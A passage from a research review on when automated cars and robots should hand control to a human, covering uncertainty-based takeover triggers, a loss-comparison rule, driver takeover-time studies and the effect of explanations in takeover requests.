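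The human supervisor chooses how often the system may request help, for example in 1% of time steps. The system then sets each threshold so that only 1% of the states it has visited score above it. To avoid passing control back and forth, it uses a stricter risk threshold for taking control back.

In a simulated task, the trained robot succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts without help, compared with 57 for a method in which the human decided when to step in. With help allowed, it succeeded in all 20 attempts. Without either the novelty or the risk score, unaided success fell to 49 of 100. Ten people then each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. They completed 9.2 robot tasks on average, compared with 5.1 with the next best methods, and found more pairs of cards.

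Whether this system makes a request depends partly on the budget, since the same state might trigger one under a 2% budget but not under a 1% budget. A full explanation of a request would therefore have to mention the supervisor's availability as well as the scene. Unlike a car travelling at 120 km/h, the robots could also wait in a queue for the supervisor.

KnowNo, the system in *Robots That Ask For Help*, uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. A language model lists possible next steps, and the robot asks a person to choose if more than one remains in the prediction set. For example, if the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, it can ask which to use. In a sorting task with a 75% success target, the robot succeeded 74% of the time and asked for help at 58% of steps, while a simpler method asked at 72%.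 Without help, the robot succeeded only 38% of the time. Ren and colleagues note that the guarantee assumes the person helps faithfully and the robot can carry out the chosen step. The first assumption may not hold for a driver who was watching a film when the car asked for help.

A third line of work, *learning to defer*, also models how well the person performs. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) trained a classifier together with a rule for passing cases to an expert. Training them together lets the classifier concentrate on cases where the expert is weak. For example, if drivers handle roadworks well but react slowly to sudden braking, a policy with limited capacity should devote more of it to sudden braking.

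In 2026, research on driving models used takeovers mainly for training. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) let a stronger driving program take over from an end-to-end model in simulation. They argue that learned novelty and risk scores may become unreliable in unfamiliar situations, and that disagreement between the two programs does not always mean danger. Their trigger simulates the next few moments and hands control to the stronger program if braking on the current path would not keep the car safe but another safe path still exists. Further training on data from these takeovers and from actual failures raised the model's success rate in unfamiliar test scenarios from 55% to 63%.

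*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) similarly collected data from before and after takeovers to train a driving VLA. In both cases a program takes over, so the handover can come late, whereas a person would need the request well before the last safe path disappears.

### When a handover is worth making

To decide whether to hand over, the car needs more than an uncertainty score. It should compare the expected outcomes of keeping control and handing over. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, if all errors are equally bad and there is no penalty for asking the expert, the best rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. They also allow for a penalty for asking. An older rule from Chow (1970) considers only that penalty and treats the person as perfect. If the penalty is c, the system should act alone only when it is at least 1 − c confident.

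In a car, the driver's chance of coping depends on how much time is left. If t is the time left, the rule becomes

hand over if L_car > L_driver(t) + c

where L_car is the expected loss if the car keeps control, L_driver(t) is the expected loss if the driver takes over with t seconds left, and c is the cost of interrupting the driver. Suppose the only serious outcome is a crash with loss D. If the car would crash with probability p and the driver with probability h(t), then L_car = pD and L_driver(t) = h(t)D. Dividing by D gives a threshold for p:

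hand over if p > h(t) + c/D

The threshold rises as time runs out. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses a similar penalty for consulting the expert, with one amount for an error and another for each request, but has no time limit.

The figures below are invented. A crash has a penalty of 1,000 units, an interruption has a penalty of 1, and the car has a 20% chance of crashing if it keeps control.

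| Time left | Driver's chance of crashing | Expected loss if the car keeps control | Expected loss after a handover | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 1% | 200 | 11 | 1.1% |
| 4 s | 10% | 200 | 101 | 10.1% |
| 2 s | 40% | 200 | 401 | 40.1% |

In this example, a handover with ten seconds left removes most of the expected loss, but one with two seconds left doubles the loss compared with no handover, because a driver who grabs the wheel without knowing about the lorry alongside may steer into it. Driving studies are needed to measure how quickly the driver's risk actually falls as the time to respond increases.

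The car can also stop by performing a minimal risk manoeuvre. If this has an expected loss of 50 units, a handover is still best at ten seconds, but stopping is best at four or two seconds. Under Regulation 157, the car also continues its own efforts after it requests a takeover.

Requesting a handover early gives the driver more time but forces the car to decide on weaker evidence. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) varied how many steps ahead a monitor looked. The monitor reacted too late when it looked only one or two steps ahead. Four steps gave the best overall balance but wrongly rejected 8% of normal driving, compared with 1% at one step. That rate reached 11% at six steps but fell to 2% at eight.

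Frequent switching is itself a drawback, so *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (2020) includes a penalty for it in the objective, alongside terms for driving quality and the amount of human control. The paper tests the method on simulated obstacle avoidance.

The two kinds of uncertainty can affect the rule differently. If the policy is uncertain because its training data didn't include this pattern of cones, a driver may still find the scene easy, so p is high and h(t) is low. If it is uncertain because low sun is blinding the camera, the driver may be blinded too. The uncertainty score might be the same in both cases, but a handover would help less in the second.

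The size of the loss also varies between situations. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, added noise, fog and brightness changes to the camera images of Alpamayo R1, a driving VLA from Nvidia. The planned path stayed accurate under more noise in scenes with stop signals than in lane keeping. But when the disturbance changed the model's written explanation, the path deviated very far in 11.8% of stop-signal cases, compared with 2.9% of lane-keeping cases. The study measured deviation rather than crashes, but the result suggests that using one uncertainty threshold for every situation would work less well than comparing expected losses.

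### Where uncertainty scores fail

The threshold rule works only if p is an accurate probability. If a car estimates a 1% chance of crashing ten seconds ahead when the true chance is 25%, the estimate falls just below the 1.1% threshold and the car keeps control. Its expected loss is 250 units, compared with 11 if it had handed over.

Planning errors can occur even when the car detects the hazard. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined simulated crashes by DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end model. In 95.9% of them, the model had detected the other road user before the collision but still planned badly. A score that measures only object detection would probably miss most of these failures.

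A model's confidence can be far from its accuracy. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, gave five models questions about driving scenes and measured the average gap between their confidence and accuracy. On questions from French driving theory tests, four of the five had gaps of about 20 percentage points or more, including Alpamayo 1.5 at 24 points. These models have at most ten billion parameters and were answering questions, not driving, so the results may not carry over to a car's own planner.

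On another set of questions, artificial glare lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 42.1% with clear images to 29.5%, while the gap between its confidence and accuracy grew from 49.5 to 63.4 points. If nearly all of that gap was overconfidence, its average confidence was a little over 90% both with and without glare. In the low-sun example, a car whose model stayed this confident in glare would not request a handover.

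Good calibration on average is not enough either. DriveFusionQA-4B had the smallest calibration gap on the driving theory questions, at 13.5 points, but its uncertainty score separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A system limited to a fixed number of requests mainly needs to rank scenes correctly, while one that compares the car's risk with the driver's also needs accurate probabilities. Mammen and colleagues found no model that did consistently well on accuracy, calibration and ranking together.

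Conformal prediction corrects many of these errors, but only if the calibration examples resemble the situations the vehicle later encounters. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may not. Their monitor still came close to its target on new scenarios, but these were of the same three types as the calibration data: hard braking, pedestrians on the road and walls.

False alarms are harder to judge, because a sensible rule produces many of them. With ten seconds left in the invented example, the car should hand over at a 2% risk of crashing, even though it would have avoided a crash on its own in 98 of 100 such cases. But a driver who has answered dozens of needless requests may respond more slowly to the next one, which would raise h(t) and make handing over less worthwhile.

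A needless handover can also cause a failure directly. *VLA Handover* notes that switching to the larger model can lower the success rate in runs that the smaller one would have completed alone. To limit false alarms, it requires two scores to exceed their thresholds, while *ThriftyDAgger* hands over if either of its two scores does. Two signals can be useful because they catch different failures. In *VLA-FAIL* (2026), one signal detected failures early but less accurately, and only the combination was reliable across tasks. Requiring both scores to be high therefore misses failures that raise only one.

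## How much time drivers need

The handover rule in the previous section depends on how quickly a driver's risk of crashing falls as the available time grows, but studies rarely measure this. Most experiments instead time the driver's response to a takeover request, and average response times range from under one second to almost twenty. They vary partly because drivers and their situations differ, and partly because researchers stop timing at different points.

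### The stages of a takeover

A driver who is watching a film must notice the car's chime and recognise it as a request to drive. The driver then looks up, moves hands to the wheel and feet to the pedals, works out what is happening on the road, and steers or brakes. The car then needs time to settle into a steady path. These stages overlap, so a driver may reach for the wheel while still checking for vehicles alongside, or steer before understanding the scene.

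*Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019) compares the definitions that earlier researchers used. The table gives examples from this comparison, from work by Forster, Petermeijer, Gold, Melcher and Eriksson, each with colleagues.

| Where the clock stops | Study | Average time | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes back on the road | Forster | 1.3–1.4 s | Reading a magazine; the lane splits in two, no traffic |
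| Hands on the wheel | Forster | 5.7–7.8 s | The same |
| Hands on the wheel or brake pressed | Petermeijer | 1.6–1.9 s | Searching a tablet screen; stationary cars seven seconds ahead |
| First steering or braking input | Gold | 2.7–3.5 s | Answering spoken questions; varying traffic |
| First steering or braking input | Melcher | 3.5 s | Playing a quiz on a phone; stopped vehicle ahead |
| Action complete | Eriksson | 4.6 s in a simulator, 3.1 s on a test track | No other task |

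Drivers in Forster's study looked up quickly but took at least four more seconds to put their hands on the wheel, so the same takeover can seem fast or slow depending on which action is timed. That choice doesn't explain all the variation, because the studies also differed in urgency. Petermeijer's drivers were seven seconds from a crash and reached the controls in under two seconds, while Forster's had no reason to hurry.

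Many researchers stop measuring takeover time when the driver reaches a steering angle of 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal 10% of the way down, according to *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019). Others use a threshold for steering acceleration or count any input.

None of these thresholds can show whether the driver understood the scene. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) report in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that, in work by Zeeb and colleagues and by Yoon and Ji, the time drivers needed to get their hands and feet ready hardly changed between scenarios. If so, the extra time in a difficult scenario probably goes into understanding it and deciding what to do.

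Some experiments also measure what drivers do after their first input. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* (Li, Xuan and Li, 2023) divides the takeover into reaction, control and recovery phases. Favaro and colleagues measured how well 40 people held their lane when they took over on a bend in a simulator. They had to watch the road throughout but got no warning before the handover. The car drifted up to 0.9 metres from the lane centre on average at 89 km/h, and up to 2 metres at 105 km/h.

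In 69% of cases, the car left its lane unintentionally, but all but one of the participants described their takeover as successful. Most (78%) began by steering and accelerating, and about a third of those later remembered braking. Measuring takeover time only up to the driver's first input would have missed what went wrong afterwards, and the drivers' own accounts would not have revealed it either.

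### Average takeover times

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Across their 520 cases, each a group of people under one set of conditions, the group averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Individual drivers must have varied even more.

Near the fast end of the range of takeover times, participants braked an average of 0.87 seconds after a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. At the slow end, drivers given a 60-second countdown took about 20 seconds, though they could probably have acted much sooner. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they take over, so a long takeover time can be a sign of care.

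To separate one influence from another, Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device instead of having free hands | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s |
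| A hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| A request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| The second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipated requests, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies, so they are less certain than the others.

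Watching a film on the car's own screen, which the car can stop, adds about 0.3 seconds to the time a driver needs to take over, while holding a phone adds more than a second. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving the arms from one task to the other took longer than perceiving and processing the request. They conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible.

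Age had no clear effect in these paired comparisons, even between groups with average ages of 23 and 67. Older people have slower reflexes, but they may take over more promptly when there is no need to rush.

The overall average probably slightly understates how long drivers take to respond, because it leaves out people who never responded. It also doesn't measure how well people drove. Some of the quickest responses involved severe braking or steering, since people respond quickest when a crash is close.

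### The slowest drivers

Takeover times cluster around two or three seconds, with a long tail of slower responses. A *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. Suppose the median is 2.4 seconds and sigma, the standard deviation of the logarithm, is 0.5. Then

mean = 2.4 × e^(0.5² ÷ 2) = 2.72 s

99th percentile = 2.4 × e^(2.326 × 0.5) = 7.7 s

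The number 2.326 is how many standard deviations above the centre of a bell curve the top 1% begins. At 100 km/h, a car covers 27.8 metres each second, which gives these distances:

| Driver | Takeover time | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.4 s | 67 m |
| Mean | 2.72 s | 76 m |
| 95th percentile | 5.5 s | 152 m |
| 99th percentile | 7.7 s | 213 m |
| 99.9th percentile | 11.3 s | 313 m |

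The mean matches the one Zhang and colleagues found, but one takeover in a hundred uses nearly three times as much road. A time budget equal to the mean would be too short in 40% of takeovers, and a seven-second budget would be too short in about 1.6%. After ten seconds, when the UN rules first allow the car to begin its own stop, about 0.2% of drivers would not yet have steered or braked. These figures cover only the response, and the driver still needs time to avoid the hazard.

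The result depends heavily on sigma. In 14 studies that reported both values, the mean was 1.123 times the median. For a lognormal distribution, that ratio corresponds to a sigma of 0.48, close to the value in the example. Liang and colleagues' review lists means and standard deviations for 28 experimental conditions, which imply sigmas from about 0.26 to 0.56. With the same median, the 99th percentile would range from 4.4 to 8.8 seconds.

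The lognormal shape is an assumption. Zhang and colleagues found that it fitted their group averages better than a normal distribution, but they did not test it on individual drivers. They also warn against using their results to estimate crash risk or choose a safe time budget, because crashes may come from rare extremes, such as a driver who is asleep. A curve fitted to people who were awake probably predicts that driver's response time poorly.

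### Time budgets and buffers

Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers travelling at 120 km/h either five or seven seconds' warning to take over. According to Liang and colleagues' review, drivers took over after an average of 2.10 seconds with the shorter warning and 2.89 seconds with the longer one. They therefore used about 0.8 of the two extra seconds before taking over. The other 1.2 seconds, or 40 metres of road, increased the time left for the manoeuvre from 2.9 to 4.1 seconds.

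Drivers took over faster with the five-second budget, but Gold and colleagues recommended at least seven seconds, and many later experiments adopted that figure. Even with seven seconds, their drivers had low situation awareness. The review reports that a meta-analysis of takeover outcomes by Weaver and DeLucia (2022) also found that the time budget influences both how soon and how well people take over.

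The review covers 100 articles. Its examples use fixed time budgets of 2 to 60 seconds, but the recommended budgets are between 5 and 15 seconds. For ten of these studies, Liang and colleagues subtracted the average takeover time from the recommended budget. The resulting buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, and the takeover time 2.65 seconds. By this measure, drivers need more than twice as much time after their first input as before it.

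However, the six-second figure is less certain than it appears. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so those experiments could not show whether more time would have helped. The average also includes a buffer of almost 12 seconds from one recommendation, 15 seconds at 60 km/h. Without it, the average falls to 5.3 seconds.

The researchers also had different goals. Yin and Pan (2020) reported that older people, judging by their own experience of the takeover, preferred 45 seconds over 15. Wan and Wu (2018) wanted a takeover to be efficient as well as safe, and considered ten seconds acceptable.

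Two experiments from 2021 come closer to measuring the crash risk needed to set a handover rule. Li, Hou and colleagues found that drivers were less likely to crash when they had a longer time buffer. In the follow-up, Li, Wang and colleagues gave drivers buffers of three, four, five or six seconds. All the drivers completed the takeover, and they liked the four-second buffer best.

### Budgets that adapt to the driver

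A fixed budget gives the same time to a driver looking at an empty road and to one holding a phone in heavy traffic. An adaptive budget starts from a prediction for the particular driver and situation:

time budget = predicted takeover time + chosen buffer

With a six-second buffer, a driver expected to need two seconds to take over would get eight, and one expected to need four would get ten. At 100 km/h, the car would have to request those takeovers 222 and 278 metres before its limit. The car sets the buffer in advance, whereas an experimenter can calculate it only after the takeover.

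To predict takeover time, a car can use its measurements of the traffic, sensors in the steering wheel and pedals, and cameras that track the driver's gaze. Liang and colleagues' review describes gaze as a strong predictor of a delayed response, although poor lighting or a blocked view can stop the camera from tracking it. Wearable devices could add heart rate, but movement makes their signals noisy. A driver's age or history is easy to store but is little help in judging whether the driver is currently distracted.

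A good prediction would reduce the spread as well as shift the average. If knowing the driver's state lowered sigma from 0.5 to 0.3 in the lognormal example, the 99th percentile would drop from 7.7 to 4.8 seconds. If sigma stayed at 0.5, adding a six-second buffer to the median would give a budget of 8.4 seconds and leave the slowest 1% of drivers 0.7 seconds or less for the manoeuvre. The buffer therefore has to cover prediction errors as well as the manoeuvre.

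In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), Liang, Calvert and van Lint studied how large the buffer should be. In their simulator, 57 people travelled at 100 km/h while doing a memory task that involved tracking the position of a blue box. Seven seconds before the car would have reached a crash scene, it beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!". The participants then had to change lanes to get past. Each person did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three levels of memory-task difficulty.

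No drivers crashed, and those with buffers of five to six seconds were the most satisfied, felt the least at risk and braked most gently. Liang and colleagues divide the buffer into time to complete the manoeuvre and extra time for comfort. They suggest at least one second for the manoeuvre, because drivers whose evasive action was shorter than that tended to rush or overreact.

The experiment gave every driver the same time budget of seven seconds, so drivers with a six-second buffer were those who had responded within a second. They may have performed well because they were skilled or because the road was empty, and the same buffer might not help a slow driver in dense traffic as much. An experiment would have to assign different buffers to similar drivers to show how much the buffer itself helps.

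After each takeover, participants also said how much more or less time they would have liked. Their preferred budget followed the line

preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 s

A driver who took 2.4 seconds to take over would want about 8.2 seconds in total. Liang and colleagues used drivers' answers to derive a rule that adds 6.35 seconds if the predicted takeover time is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. The rule matched drivers' preferences with 13% less error on average than a fixed seven seconds did.

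This is a modest gain, especially as the comparison apparently used the same participants whose answers had produced the rule. Nobody has yet driven with the rule. It also has an odd drop at three seconds. A driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds in total, but a slower driver with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. A smooth formula such as the line above would avoid this.

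More time is not always better. If the request comes long before any hazard is visible, the driver may take it for a false alarm and go back to the phone. Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied two-stage warnings, in which an early alert precedes the actual request. Drivers preferred a seven-second gap, and with a nine-second gap they paid more attention to their other task. Stating a reason might make an early request more believable.

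Liang and colleagues' review proposes that outcomes follow an upside-down U as the time budget grows. They improve steeply once the budget exceeds the takeover time, level off, and then decline slowly. The review gives no measured values for this curve, and its outcome combines safety with comfort and efficiency, so part of the decline could reflect drivers' annoyance at the wait rather than worse driving.

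Adaptive budgets are also of little use in an emergency, when there are no spare seconds to allocate. Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, restricts them to situations the car can foresee, such as the end of a motorway section, roadworks or severe weather. Even for these events, the level 3 system that Mercedes brought to market gave every driver the same ten seconds.

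### Real roads and the limits of simulators

Takeovers on public roads look much faster than those in simulators. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi examined data from tests of self-driving cars in California between 2014 and 2017, including 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall mean of 1.14 seconds from these figures, less than half the 2.72 seconds for takeovers that mostly took place in simulators.

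Much of the difference arises because these were test drivers, whose job was to supervise the car. *Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Test Drivers*, in the California Code of Regulations, allows testing only if the driver is in physical control or is "actively monitoring" the vehicle and able to take over immediately, so they should not have been watching a film.

*Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) describes the drivers in the first year of these reports as formally trained and constantly alert. The companies told them to take control as often as they felt necessary. When the system failed, drivers for both Google and Mercedes-Benz took over after about 0.83 seconds on average, close to the 0.82-second reaction time that an earlier study found for ordinary braking in test vehicles. The California figures therefore resemble an attentive driver's reflexes more than the response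 of someone who has to rebuild situation awareness.

The roads and the measurements differed as well. Of the 652 system failures that Dixit and colleagues analysed, 639 happened on streets and only 13 on highways or motorways. Reaction time was measured from the alert until the driver "assumed manual control", which may not match the steering and braking thresholds used in simulator studies. The companies reported the times themselves, and some gave only an upper limit such as "less than one second". *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019) notes that only early versions of the annual reports required these times, so the data cannot show how later drivers compare.

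Even trained drivers may react more slowly as they come to trust the car. Dixit and colleagues found that reaction times rose with miles driven, which they interpret as a sign of growing trust. Owners of a level 3 car would presumably trust it at least as much, since it lets them look away from the road.

Even a driver who takes over promptly may not avoid a crash. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues describe a Waymo prototype that had decided to yield to a pedestrian but did not stop. The test driver took control as a precaution and had little choice but to brake. A car changing lanes behind the prototype then hit it.

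Because so much differs, the gap between 1.14 and 2.72 seconds cannot show how simulators distort takeover times. Eriksson's experiments offer a closer comparison, since drivers in both settings had no other task. They completed the takeover in 3.08 seconds in a Tesla on a closed track and 4.56 seconds in a simulator. This suggests that simulators can make people look slower than they are, perhaps because participants see less reason to hurry when a crash can't hurt anyone.

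Other features of experiments make people look faster. Participants know a takeover is coming, and most practise first. In the experiment with the blue box, the request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started, and each person had a ten-minute practice drive before the nine takeovers. The owner of a level 3 car might get one request after an hour of quiet driving and the next weeks later. Zhang and colleagues found that people were a full second faster the second time, and 92 of their 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions. For an inexperienced owner, the first takeover may be more relevant, but averages over repeated trials don't show it separately.

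Experiments are also too small to reveal the slowest responses. The 57 participants completed at most 513 takeovers. If one takeover in 1,000 lasts longer than 11.3 seconds, as in the lognormal example, an experiment of that size would probably contain none. Only five of Zhang and colleagues' 129 studies used a real car, so road experiments do not supply the missing data. Zhang and colleagues still consider simulators useful for finding the direction of an effect, for example that holding a phone slows drivers' responses, even if the exact times differ on the road.

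Finally, a real car may not give as much notice as an experimenter programs into a simulated one. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two production-style systems in real vehicles, which drifted out of their lanes when the systems reached their limits. One car requested a takeover an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Even California's test drivers, who took an average of 0.83 seconds to respond, would usually have been too late.

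## Explanations given with the request

Listening to a reason given with the takeover request uses part of the driver's time budget. The times below are calculated for four kinds of message at 2.5 words per second, an ordinary speaking rate, and the distances assume a car travelling at 120 km/h.

| Kind of message | Example | Words | Time to speak | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | "Take over" | 2 | 0.8 s | 27 m |
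| Cue to the cause | "Thick fog" | 2 | 0.8 s | 27 m |
| Instruction | "Brake" | 1 | 0.4 s | 13 m |
| Full reason | "Low sun is hiding the lane markings, so the car cannot keep its lane" | 14 | 5.6 s | 187 m |

A command tells the driver to take control, an instruction names an action, and a cue gives the driver something to look for.

If a chime takes half a second and "Take over" another 0.8 seconds, about 1.4 seconds of the average 2.72-second takeover remain, which is enough for three words of explanation. A longer explanation ends after the average driver has begun to steer or brake. It may still help the driver choose a lane, but the driver has to listen to it while following the traffic.

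A driver who waited for the chime, the command and the full reason before beginning an average takeover would finish with 0.4 of the ten seconds left. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which a few participants let a warning sound finish before they took control, and then crashed in the simulator.

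A message can be long without giving a reason. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a simulator study in which some drivers were allowed to sleep, the car used 15 spoken words to ask for a prompt takeover and announce when the automation would switch off. The message took about six seconds to say and didn't mention the cause. The drivers had 30 seconds, so there was time for a message of this length.

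### Effects on speed

The clearest evidence that giving a reason makes drivers respond faster comes from *Effect of Transparency and Message Framing on Drivers' Subjective Perceptions and Behaviors* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), in which 31 people in their twenties received one of four messages seven seconds before the car would have reached an accident. Two messages named the accident, as in "An accident ahead, slowing down = fewer collisions", and two left it out. Within each pair, one message described the benefit of slowing down and the other described the harm of not slowing down.

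Each person drove with all four messages. They began to steer or brake 0.88 seconds sooner when the message named the accident, even though that message was longer. Given the standard error, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.6 seconds. Describing harm instead of benefit made no clear difference to takeover time, but it irritated people more.

The 0.88-second difference may have another explanation. When the message left out the accident, the experimenter also pressed the brake to imitate automatic slowing, so drivers may have responded later because the car was already doing what the message recommended. The drivers in the study had no other task, unlike a level 3 driver watching a film.

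Other experiments found no such gain. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) describes a simulator study in which 64 drivers had either a basic or an explanatory display. The explanatory display did not significantly shorten takeover time for planned or unplanned takeovers.

*Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) describes a simulator study in which 30 participants each took two drives with a small talking robot. In the first drive the robot gave reasons unprompted, and in the second the driver had to ask for them. Average takeover times hardly differed, and nine participants never asked for a reason. But everyone took the drives in the same order, so practice could have hidden a benefit of unprompted reasons. The researchers also measured takeover time from the end of the words "please take over",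 which excludes any time spent on earlier speech.

Kim, van Egmond and Happee (2021), in *Effects of User Interfaces on Take-Over Performance*, reviewed 25 simulator studies, including Forster's study of drivers who were reading magazines. When those drivers heard a spoken explanation ("Unclear lane ahead, please take over soon") as well as a beep, they put their hands on the wheel sooner, but they did not look at the road any sooner. By contrast, Colley and colleagues cite an experiment by Walch in which a "Fog" alert made takeovers slower.

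Researchers have therefore not repeatedly shown that giving drivers a reason makes them take over faster. Most of these samples are also too small to rule out a difference of a few tenths of a second in either direction.

### Effects on control

In the 64-driver study, the explanatory display had a much larger effect on how people drove after taking over. Variation in steering angle was 58% lower than with the basic display, and variation in sideways speed was 46% lower. However, drivers received explanations before, during and after the driving task. They may have steered more smoothly because they had learned beforehand what to expect, so an explanation given only in the request might not have the same effect.

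A 2024 experiment on level 3 automation varied only the message shown with the takeover request. Twenty people aged 22 to 29 rode towards an intersection at 50 km/h, and a simulated sensor fault triggered the request 100 to 150 metres before the intersection. A tablet serving as the car's central screen displayed either the request alone or the request with the reason for the fault, its outcome (what the car could no longer do), or both. Each person drove once with each version.

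| Message | Successful takeovers | Gain in self-rated situation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 20% | – |
| Reason | 35% | 3.75 points |
| Outcome | 70% | 5.05 points |
| Reason and outcome | 90% | 5.65 points |

Stating the outcome helped more than stating the reason, probably because a driver who reads that the car can't find the lane knows what to take care of, while one who reads that a camera has failed must first work out what the camera was for.

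But a takeover counted as successful if the driver then turned the way the navigation route required, and the route was on the same screen as the message. A message that made people look at the screen for longer could have raised the success rate without making anyone drive more safely. With only 20 people, mostly students, the percentages are also rough.

*Why did my car just do that?* reports probably the best-known experiment on this question, although it tested automatic braking, not a takeover. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) divided 64 students into four groups. As the simulated car braked for a hazard, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard both in one sentence, and the fourth heard nothing. Students who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both.

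Giving the reason for braking ("Obstacle ahead") helped only when the car also announced the braking. By itself, the reason made no difference compared with silence, so the results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that "why" messages improve driving. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" alone encourages drivers to leave the driving to the car, and adding the obstacle may counteract this. They found no effect on five other measures of safe driving, including collisions. If the six measures were independent, at least one result this strong would occur by luck about 6% of the time.

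Better control is a fairly common finding, but each of these experiments measured it differently and none replicates another's result. The most consistent evidence comes from studies of augmented reality, which draws markings over the driver's view of the road. In all four that Kim and colleagues reviewed, people drove better after the takeover, but there was no significant change in how quickly they took over. However, most of those markings showed a route, so they told drivers what to do more than why they had to take over.

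### Effects on situation awareness

The specific things a message names can matter more than how much information it contains. Earlier work with general alerts had suggested that drivers need at least eight seconds to regain adequate situation awareness. One experiment on younger drivers, part of a line of research that includes *Effective cues for accelerating young drivers' time to transfer control* (Wright, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), tested whether more specific spoken alerts could help in as little as four seconds.

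Each driver heard one of four kinds of alert: a general one, one describing a risky road feature and its location, one naming the threat and the required action, or one combining the feature with the threat. Eye tracking showed which drivers looked for the hidden hazard. Describing the road feature raised detection by almost 40% compared with the general alert or the one naming the threat. The combined alert did no better than the one describing only the road feature.

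For a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, the useful message would be something like "parked van on the right", not "pedestrian, slow down", because the driver can already see the van and so knows where to look. This evidence comes from a single simulator experiment with young drivers, but its measure of awareness is better than most because the researchers recorded where people looked instead of asking how aware they felt.

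The self-ratings in the 2024 experiment are consistent with its success rates. The self-ratings are weaker evidence, because people who have just read an explanation may feel that they understand the situation even when they do not.

Colley and colleagues compared the two kinds of measure in an online study. They showed 225 people a one-minute video of a car approaching roadworks, with the takeover request 11 seconds before the end. Some groups got only "Please take over control". Others also got "Roadwork ahead", and others got the distance and speed limit as well. The most detailed version added highlights on the road scene. Half of these groups only saw the information, and half also heard it. Another group got no request.

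Afterwards, the viewers answered four questions about the scene, such as the colour of the vehicle in front and the number of people at the roadworks. Those who got only the command averaged 1.16 correct answers without speech and 1.12 with it. Those who also got the reason averaged 1.16 without speech and 1.20 with it. Those who received no request averaged 1.72, but none of the pairwise differences between groups was significant.

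More detailed versions scored between 1.40 and 1.84, but one of the questions asked for the speed limit, which those versions stated. Only two of the 25 people who saw the reason without the speed limit could report the limit, compared with 16 of the 25 who saw both. The viewers also watched attentively throughout and had no car to control. The experiment therefore shows that people remember information they see on a display, but it provides no evidence that "Roadwork ahead" helps them notice anything else.

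### Effects on trust and comfort

People usually like getting a reason, which is the most common finding. In the 64-driver study, the explanatory display raised trust and perceived safety by more than 1.4 standard deviations. Participants in Zhang, Peng and colleagues' study rated messages that named the accident about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. Drivers in Forster's study found the spoken explanation more useful and satisfying, and those in Walch's were more comfortable with the fog alert even though it slowed them down.

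There are exceptions. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) cites a study in which people preferred an early warning without an explanation to an explanation that arrived with the request. They liked an early warning with an explanation best. Colley and colleagues found no significant differences in how satisfying or useful people rated the versions tested.

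How comfortable drivers feel is also a poor measure of how safely they drive. Koo and colleagues report that the group with the fewest road-edge errors was also the most anxious, which they attribute to having too much to process at once. The figures behind this finding are hard to follow because the group described as least positive has the higher score on a scale where higher should mean more positive. If the finding holds, it presents a problem for carmakers, since customers may prefer the message that helps them less. A driver who trusts the car more may also watch the road less before the next request.

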